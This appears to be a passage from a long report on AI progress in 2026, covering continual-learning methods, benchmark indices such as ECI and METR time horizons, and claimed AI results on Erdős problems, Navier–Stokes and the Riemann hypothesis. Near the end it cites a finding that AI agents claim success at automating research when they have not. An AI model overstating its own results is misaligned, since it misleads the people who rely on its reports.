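Patel says that people often become productive only after six months in a job, and that a large enough context might hold all six months. By the task-cost yardstick, six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, would be 100 million to a billion tokens. Several models accept 1 to 2 million tokens, according to Transformer. At about 70 kilobytes per token, as in DeepSeek-V3, even 100 million tokens for a single worker would need 7 terabytes, about a third of the memory in a rack of 72 GB300s. Answers can also get worse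 as the context grows. Amodei told Patel that this may happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle.

Memory files store much less. The agent writes down what seems useful, and later copies read or search the notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested how much feedback from deployment helps agents with fixed parameters. An agent using the model Mistral Large succeeded on 6.4 percent of attempts without memory, 10.3 percent with a form of memory labeled "experience" in the study, and 17 percent with another labeled "instruction". Of 84 tasks that the agent never solved without memory, it solved 5 with experience memory and 22 with instruction memory.

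However, the agent kept more of its earlier solutions with experience (88 percent) than with instruction (65 percent). A model can therefore lose earlier solutions even when its parameters stay fixed. The memory helped the agent solve more tasks but did little to make it dependable. On the strictest measure, success on all four attempts, the two forms tied at 3.1 percent.

### Putting lessons into the parameters

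Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the most common way to limit the damage from an update. The developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition. If a layer multiplies its input by a 10,000 by 10,000 table of numbers, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 10,000, so the developer trains 160,000 numbers instead of 100 million. According to Transformer, Google already lets business customers adapt Gemini this way, but the method suits small adjustments better than large new skills.

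Forgetting can still occur within the addition when the model learns one task after another. Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, train small corrections to the model's intermediate results instead. Similar tasks share a correction, and training penalises it for straying from its earlier behaviour. Each task also has a private correction that later tasks can't overwrite. They report better performance and less forgetting than strong LoRA-based methods. However, their system learns a series of distinct tasks, and ordinary jobs are not divided so neatly.

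With sparse memory updates, a model stores knowledge in a large table of small entries, and each token uses only a few of them. When new text arrives, training changes only the entries that this text uses much more than other text does. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on older general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with sparse updates. However, the test covered facts rather than skills, and the method requires a model designed with such a table.

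In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own training material. The model restated each passage as a list of implications and trained on them, and the researchers rewarded the restatements that helped most. It then correctly answered 47 percent of questions about the passages without having the text available, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passages alone. As the model trained on more passages one after another, its performance on earlier ones declined.

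Google has tried to build learning into the running model. Its Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that changes its own parameters whenever the text is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Google's researchers reported that it could find facts in texts of more than 2 million tokens. But because the memory has a fixed size, it gradually loses some of what it stored, and what it learns stays in one running copy unless somebody saves it. In Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, different parts of a model learn at different speeds. The published experiments on both designs used models far smaller than the leading ones.

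The clearest case of a deployed system that keeps learning is much narrower. Tab, a model in the programming tool Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit. Patel reports that it learns from more than 400 million requests a day by predicting which suggestions users accept. Every request gives the same kind of feedback, so a method that needs a huge number of examples still works. No single employee or firm could supply that many. Patel had not seen a model learn different things for different users in this way.

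He considers on-policy self-distillation a promising way around this. After a long session, the copy with the full session in its context acts as teacher, and the same model without that context acts as student. The student attempts a task, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The method needs no automatic check of the final result and gives feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning may give one reward for the whole attempt. It is also meant to transfer the session's lessons without making the model memorise the session. One weakness is that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt continues from text the teacher would never have written, so the feedback stops being useful.

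### Whether notes and new releases are enough

Many people in AI doubt that companies need any of these methods. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted by Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Agents' time horizons have kept doubling every few months even though their parameters stay fixed after deployment, so they can do much longer tasks without learning on the job. Many jobs may need only a capable agent with written instructions.

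Patel grants that better use of context could help a great deal, but he thinks relying on it wastes what the copies find out. He estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50 percent of their computing to run models, and that almost none of this work improves the answers anyone else gets. Larger contexts would not fix that, because one copy's context does not help a copy in another firm.

New releases pass on some experience. Developers can see where their models fail, collect data from users who allow it and train the next version accordingly. If a new version comes out every three months, a lesson takes an average of six weeks to reach users, even if the developer includes it in the next one. Much of what a copy learns in a firm can't be passed on this way, because it is confidential or useless elsewhere. Releases are therefore a reasonable way to teach models general skills, such as how to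 use a new programming tool, but not what one finance director wants.

Predictions of when a breakthrough will come vary widely. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but the published results so far fall well short of one. In a reply to Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, because he expects automated programmers to speed up the research. In 2025, Patel estimated 2032. He later predicted that companies would release partial versions first and that rivals would quickly copy them, which would keep any one company from pulling far ahead.

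Measurements provide little evidence of how much an agent improves over weeks of real use. According to AI Engineer, the first version of Continual Learning Bench compared saved conversations, summaries, retrieved memories and notepads, but did not test changes to the model's parameters. Everyday experience is hard to interpret because an assistant that seems better after two months may be running a newer model, or its user may have learned to give clearer instructions. A fair test would keep the model version fixed and give an agent comparable jobs in its first and sixth weeks, then compare its results with those of a second agent whose memory the researchers erased every night.

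## How much better each generation of models is

Released models learn little from their work, so most improvement comes with the next model. On the broadest available index, the best models have improved almost twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, and the length of the software tasks they can complete has doubled every three to five months. It is less clear how much of this is a quality advantage, because most of the tests cover work that skilled people can already do.

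### Combining tests that models soon exhaust

A test can tell models apart only while they still get a fair share of it wrong, and Epoch AI finds that this period usually lasts one to three years. Even a perfect model may not reach 100 percent, because tests contain errors. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives the example of ImageNet, an image-recognition test in which about 6 percent of the validation labels are wrong or ambiguous.

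The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins dozens of tests into one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, which measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit the whole collection of scores. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, where a test is most informative. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

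A gap of 10 points means different things on different tests. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope, a model that goes from 140 to 150 should improve from 25 to 72 percent. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a shallow slope, the same model should improve from 39 to 59 percent. Actual scores in mathematics, from Epoch AI, vary just as much:

| Model | ECI | Mock AIME competition | FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 |
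|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 7% | 1% |
| o1 (December 2024) | about 141 | 73% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 150 | 91% | 27% |

The step from 130 to 141 greatly improved the models' competition results but barely changed their results on the harder test. The next step raised both by 18 percentage points.

Individual releases add much less than 10 points. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index changed 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks. At 15 points a year, each change of leader adds only about 2 points, a difference too small for the index to measure reliably. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 (90 percent interval about 152 to 158), and GPT-5.2 was third with 152 (149 to 157). Comparisons over a year or more are much more reliable.

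### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a break, to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the record rises by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90 percent intervals are wide. The later rate could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the break could have come as early as March 2023.

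Reasoning models probably caused most of the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, judging each by how well it predicted results not used to fit it. On three measures, the best predictions came from using separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The earlier analysis used two lines that had to meet, which can't represent a sudden jump. That may be why it put the break five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

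The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on these conditions in training. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can use programs to check answers and reward correct ones. The speedup may have been smaller in other kinds of work.

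The faster pace has continued but has not obviously accelerated again. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a more natural unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. To calculate it, METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)<sup>k</sup>

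where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, t is the time the task takes a person, and k measures how quickly success falls off. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the odds are four to one.

METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but an 80 percent horizon of only 70 minutes. Those figures imply a k of about 0.6, meaning that the model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It would complete about 60 percent of six-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour ones, so the 12-hour horizon is a poor guide to which tasks it can reliably finish.

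Estimates of how fast the horizon grows depend on the period and on the tasks:

| Period and version | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original long-run estimate | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

METR (2026) added the new tasks to its collection in January 2026. The change cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing reinforcement learning from a small base, and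 can't sustain that pace once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget.

METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its collection has too few tasks that long. When a model's success rate falls as gradually with task length as Opus 4.6's does, doubling the horizon raises success on tasks near that length by only about 10 percentage points. If a collection had ten such tasks, one extra success could roughly double the estimate. METR therefore gives the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in early 2026, as "at least 16 hours". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also sometimes omits newer models because METR can't test every release.

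### How quickly two hard tests fell

FrontierMath's Tier 4 contains research-level problems that specialists wrote to resist AI for years. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI declared the tier exhausted. Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not exactly comparable. But the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

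Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test puts the player into small interactive environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September.

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 percent with the same parameters but different software around the model. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard software, which is the same for all models. For the higher one, ARC Prize used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. According to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, this set-up preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. This is a fair test of a product that normally does the same, but OpenAI's launch chart compared the result with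 those of older models tested under less favourable conditions.

The software added 37 percentage points, slightly more than the 33-point gap between Opus 5 in July and Astra on the standard software. A player who forgets their plan after every move will do badly, however clever. So a test score can rise because the model is better or because the software lets a model use abilities it already had.

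### What the gains consist of

A model's time horizon can lengthen without the model becoming able to think of anything new. Suppose any error ruins a task, and the model has a 1 percent chance of an error at each step. It will complete a 69-step task half the time. If the error rate falls to half a percent, the horizon doubles to 138 steps, even though the model does nothing at any step that it couldn't do before.

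Reliability alone doesn't explain the data very well, though. If the chance of error were constant throughout a task, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth. The model must have failed some fairly short tasks while completing much longer ones, so the kind of task mattered as well as its length.

Models can also score higher when they reason for longer. Epoch AI scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.1 on the index without reasoning tokens and 142.5 when it could use up to 32,000. That difference equals about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, the score rose by 1.9 points without reasoning and 3.4 points with it. In this family, at least, nearly half of the 3.4-point gain came from making better use of the extra tokens.

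Cheaper attempts can have a similar effect. If a new model costs a third as much per attempt, a customer with a fixed budget can make three attempts instead of one and keep the best, provided they can recognise it.

Tests that forbid written reasoning (also called chain of thought, or "CoT") give better evidence that the underlying model has improved. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gave Astra tasks that it had to answer immediately, so persistence can't explain the result. Its 50 percent horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though the plausible range extends from 8 minutes to an hour because few of the tasks were hard enough to challenge the model. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to forecast that such horizons would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

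A time horizon can't by itself establish a quality advantage, meaning the ability to do what the best people cannot. METR bases task lengths on the time skilled people take, so people can do every task. The same is true of a mathematics test whose authors know the answers. Unsolved problems are a better test of whether models have surpassed the best people.

### Giving people and AI the same time

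Comparing AI systems with people under different time limits can help separate speed from quality. A system that is only faster should lead when time is short and lose its lead as people get longer to work, while a system that thinks better should stay ahead.

METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts seven problems in machine-learning research, such as making code run faster on a chip. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried ideas much faster but gained less from extra time.

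Those agents used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than 30 ECI points below Astra, so the crossover at eight hours is out of date. On the long computer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI estimates that Astra scores about 7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and needs roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Unlike RE-Bench, though, a single time and score can't show whether people would catch up if they had longer to work.

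ARC-AGI-3 counts moves instead of minutes, so speed gives no advantage. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted by OpenAI, reported that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. That is good evidence of human-level learning in small, unfamiliar games, but RE-Bench's problems were much closer to the work that forecasts of rapid progress depend on.

### Comparing index points with numbers of copies

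The index gains about 15 points a year, while the number of agents that the world's chips could run grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. These rates can't be compared directly, because ratios are meaningful for the number of agents but not for index scores. A model that scores 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one that scores 130. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning those two scores to reference models, and if it had chosen 1,300 and 1,500 instead, the same progress would be 150 points a year.

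Equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. *General capability* adds that people design tests with current models in mind, which can distort the trend. New tests appear often, and Epoch AI began tracking 22 more in two months, according to its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

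One proposal is to express a gain as the extra training compute that would produce it. Families of models trained on the same amount of data allow a rough estimate, because compute within a family grows in proportion to the number of parameters. According to values published by Epoch AI, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama 2 from 94 to 114 on the index, while going from 8 to 405 billion raised Llama 3.1 only from 115 to 128.

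A year's progress of 15.5 points is equivalent to about 6 times as much training compute at Llama 2's rate, and about 140 times as much at Llama 3.1's. These rates are very uncertain, since the interval for the smallest Llama 2 model is over 30 points wide.

By Ord's rule of thumb, a fivefold increase in training compute helps about as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used on each task. A year's progress would then match giving an older model between 14 and 1,200 times as much compute per task. Even the low end exceeds the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity, which suggests that developers have gained more from better models than they could have by running last year's model for longer on this year's chips. But this comparison holds only if extra reasoning keeps helping, and on many problems it stops helping well before a 14-fold increase. In those cases, the newer model can do things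 that the old one couldn't do with any affordable amount of extra compute.

The conversion also depends on what developers want, since a gain that takes a lot of training compute to produce isn't necessarily valuable. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published its own figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, and proposed using it to judge the pace of progress. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. Models don't run out of room to improve on perplexity as they do on a fixed list of questions, but the measure leaves out everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning.

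The other common conversion ranks a model against people. On an IQ scale, about one person in 6 scores above 115, one in 44 above 130 and one in 740 above 145. If a model improved from 115 to 145, its developer could do something like hire many copies of the best person in a crowd of 740 instead of the best in a crowd of six. This conversion puts quality and numbers into related units. It works badly for models that are far above people on some tests and below them on others, and it fails once a model passes the best person, because there is nobody left to compare it with.

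### Slower gains on real work

High test scores have often coincided with poor results on jobs. By October 2025, GPT-5 could already solve 91 percent of the mock AIME problems. That month, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5 percent of a set of freelance projects, Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. A year later, six models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two leading models on its index, according to its *Our latest work*. However, a pass-or-fail standard can't show how much closer the newer models came to passing.

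Part of the reason is that tests leave out some kinds of work. Epoch AI points out that METR's time-horizon tasks don't require a model to coordinate five projects at once or to work with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success.

The models of November 2026 improved moderately, according to their developers' own figures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. On another of OpenAI's work tests, it scored 6.2 points higher and generated 22 percent fewer tokens. In Anthropic's table, reproduced in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on a software-engineering test, compared with 62.3 percent for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier.

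Users may not notice gains of this size in everyday work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the newsletter writer thezvi found Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but clearly worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. This would make sense if the older model could already do most of what people ask. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor who tests new models on his own projects, calls Fable 5.2 almost a general intelligence, though he still finds that it does parts of many tasks much worse than people do.

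Ramez Naam went further in September 2026, arguing that OpenAI's models had shown no clear improvement that year on real research tasks from inside the company, even as test scores, as measured by the ECI, continued to rise.

One reply is that a model can improve while its score barely changes, if the test is still far too hard for it. Under the ECI's formula, a model 20 points below a test's difficulty scores about 1.5 percent if the test's slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's, and gaining 5 points raises its score only to about 4 percent. A test with a few dozen tasks is too small to distinguish those scores. This reply is convincing only where scores are very low, and if it is right, scores should rise rapidly later.

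Evidence from Anthropic points the other way from Naam's. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of the company's risk reports was weak evidence of how much its models were speeding up research, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's poor record at estimating such effects. By November METR had made its own estimate, which was that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, according to Globaia. METR warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Naam's evidence concerns a different company, and METR's estimate covers everything that affects Anthropic's progress, so they could both be right.

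Large gains in programming can come with only a modest gain in research. METR's Thomas Kwa, speaking for himself, argues that work other than coding can limit how much more code researchers produce. By Amdahl's law, if that other work originally took half their time, even instant coding would at most double their output.

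## Whether models surpass top experts on open-ended work

Showing that a model has surpassed the best people requires open-ended work, where nobody knows the answer in advance and someone has to judge the result. Mathematics now has several striking results of this kind, but most other fields have few.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison must test the model against leading experts, since a model can beat most of a profession and still be far below its best members. The task must have no answer key. The experts and the model need comparable time and tools, or the result may reflect speed or numbers instead of better thinking. Judges should not know who produced which piece of work. Researchers should record any help people gave the model, including choosing the problem, suggesting an approach and discarding its failed attempts.

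*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists four objections that Terence Tao raised in a 2026 lecture to how AI companies report their models' results in mathematics. Companies announce successes but not failures, they often don't disclose the cost or the number of attempts, outsiders can't tell how much people guided the model, and part of a solution may already be in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely attempt the same problems.

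In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had obtained new results on ten problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. OpenAI did not say how many, so a success rate can't be calculated. Ten successes would be astonishing in 20 attempts but much less so in 2,000.

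People can also mistake a model's retrieval of a published solution for a new result. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Headlines also conflate three findings: that a model is better than a typical professional, that it is better than the best person in the field, and that it can do what people could not do at all, which is the only one of the three that is a quality advantage.

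### Sixty-eight open problems

Erdős posed over a thousand problems, and in August 2026 Thomas Bloom's website listed 652 of them as unsolved. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Bloom therefore chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult, where a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

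To solve a problem, a model has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, no human guidance and no internet access, though it could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

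Astra's real budget was larger than intended because the researchers priced its tokens at about half their actual cost. Its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. To correct for this, Adamczewski and Bloom left out a third solution, which had cost $405.

They also made further attempts with larger budgets and different software around the model. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
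|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the scored run. The first two solutions therefore cost about $10,000 each, including failed attempts, and the next three about $67,000 each.

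Running more copies of Astra would probably not have helped much. Astra completed between two and five attempts on each of 56 problems it never solved, for a total of 172 attempts. If its average chance of success on those attempts had been 2 percent, the probability of all 172 failing would be only about 3 percent. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its success seems to have depended far more on the problem than on luck.

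Two months later, by 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget.

The Erdős test is a good comparison with experts in that the attempts had no human help and a proof checker applies the same standard whoever wrote the proof. But the test didn't include a group of mathematicians working under the same limits. At the $50 to $100 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for a software engineer, $300 would pay for three to six hours of work, and hardly anyone could solve one of these problems in that time. Mathematicians have had far longer, though, since Problem 1 dates from 1931 and most of the others have received a lot of attention in recent decades.

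On the five problems it solved, Astra did in a few days or less what specialists had failed to do in decades. This is good evidence that it surpassed the best people on particular problems, but not across the field, since Astra, like the specialists, failed to solve 63 others. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone happened to miss.

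Requiring models to use Lean may hide some of their ability. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to include a full proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that avoids this difficulty by using human referees. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but never published. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and 30 referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing their source. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. First Proof has the best judging of the mathematical tests, but it can't show that AI surpassed the contributors, because they had solved all ten problems. The choice of problems also favours people, since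 the contributors chose ones they had solved.

### Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's October release

The most prestigious open problems have come with much poorer records. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system, using the 10,000 agents mentioned earlier, had proved that it does not always stay smooth. In their proof, the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

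The fluid in OpenAI's proof starts at rest, and an outside force pushes it. Quanta Magazine explains that the official problem allows this as long as the force is "smooth", or mathematically well behaved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, said the question had "apparently been settled". Under its rules, a solution must be in print for two years and generally accepted by mathematicians before the institute will consider it. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

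This is a much weaker comparison with experts than the Erdős test. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that running the agents cost millions of dollars by OpenAI's estimate, far more than most mathematicians could ever spend on a problem. There is also a dispute about human help. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related equations and kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their work. OpenAI denied it, citing an internal rather than an independent investigation.

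In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the proof's Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Mathematicians had spent a month reading an argument that the computer had not checked. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

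On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Counts of the results in them range from 377 to 706, presumably because people group related manuscripts differently. Most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine account summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). This suggests that people steered the work very little once it had begun, though somebody still had to choose the problems.

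Mathematicians have responded with both admiration and irritation. At a meeting at the Royal Society in late October, many complained that companies were flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers while keeping the details of other results secret. Their criticism is mostly that the work is hard to check and learn from, which doesn't imply that the verified results are wrong. Because of this difficulty, specialists will need a long time to say which of the several hundred proofs contain important new ideas.

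### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest result so far came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of what is now called the zeta function all lie on one line. Their positions determine how far the number of primes can stray from the usual estimate. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) had given a 10 percent chance that any more of these problems would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

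Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so the communities used a version that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly, and dozens of people compiled the code. Several separate programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

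The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but it is much harder to say who found it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts of the argument. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

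In an earlier result, from August 2026, Claude worked with less guidance and raised the minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line. It tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself check its work, while the people in charge did little more than encourage it, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*. Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians examined the result and that Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. James Maynard of Oxford said at the time that none of these approaches could lead to a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis.

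With almost no steering, Claude got a partial result by an approach that led no further, and with months of expert guidance it helped prove the full result. This was not a controlled comparison, since the time and effort also differed. Because an expert guided the work, the proof is evidence that an expert working with a model can surpass experts working without one. It is unknown whether the model would have proved the full result alone.

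Some philosophers reject the achievement altogether. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. By that definition, 17 million lines that nobody has read are not yet a proof. The definition is stricter than needed to decide whether Riemann was right, but they identify a real gap. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, quoted in McBurnett (2026), *After the heroes*, says nobody knows that yet.

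Because machines are producing so many proofs, Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and simplifying results. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that researchers are already developing shorter versions of the Riemann proof.

### Science and AI research

Claims of discovery are harder to assess outside mathematics because few other fields have a checker as strict as Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model may still have contributed something useful, but nobody can call the result an AI discovery without separating the model's contribution from the group's. The case fails the requirement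 for a record of human help.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) used a better method for judging research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not look up the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

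The authors had worked on the same questions, so they were well qualified to judge, but they might also have preferred their own approach. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the result fits the earlier evidence that models speed up coding more than research.

Owen and Bye took a similar view in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October 2026 article for Epoch AI subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An agent's own report of success is weak evidence, which is one more reason to have independent judges.

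### Persuasion and forecasting

The evidence is better for persuasion, because researchers can measure what listeners do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Canvassers are working professionals, so an AI that beats them has an advantage over ordinary practitioners. Debate champions are among the best at a closely related skill, but they train to win formal contests, and the best person at persuading a stranger may be a salesman or a preacher. Some of the AI's lead could also come from speed, since a model can write a detailed reply in seconds. Giving people an hour to prepare each reply would help show how much.

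For the first time, an AI system has won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. Such tournaments are unusually fair in that everyone answers the same questions and forecasts are scored against what happens, so no judge can favour people or machines.

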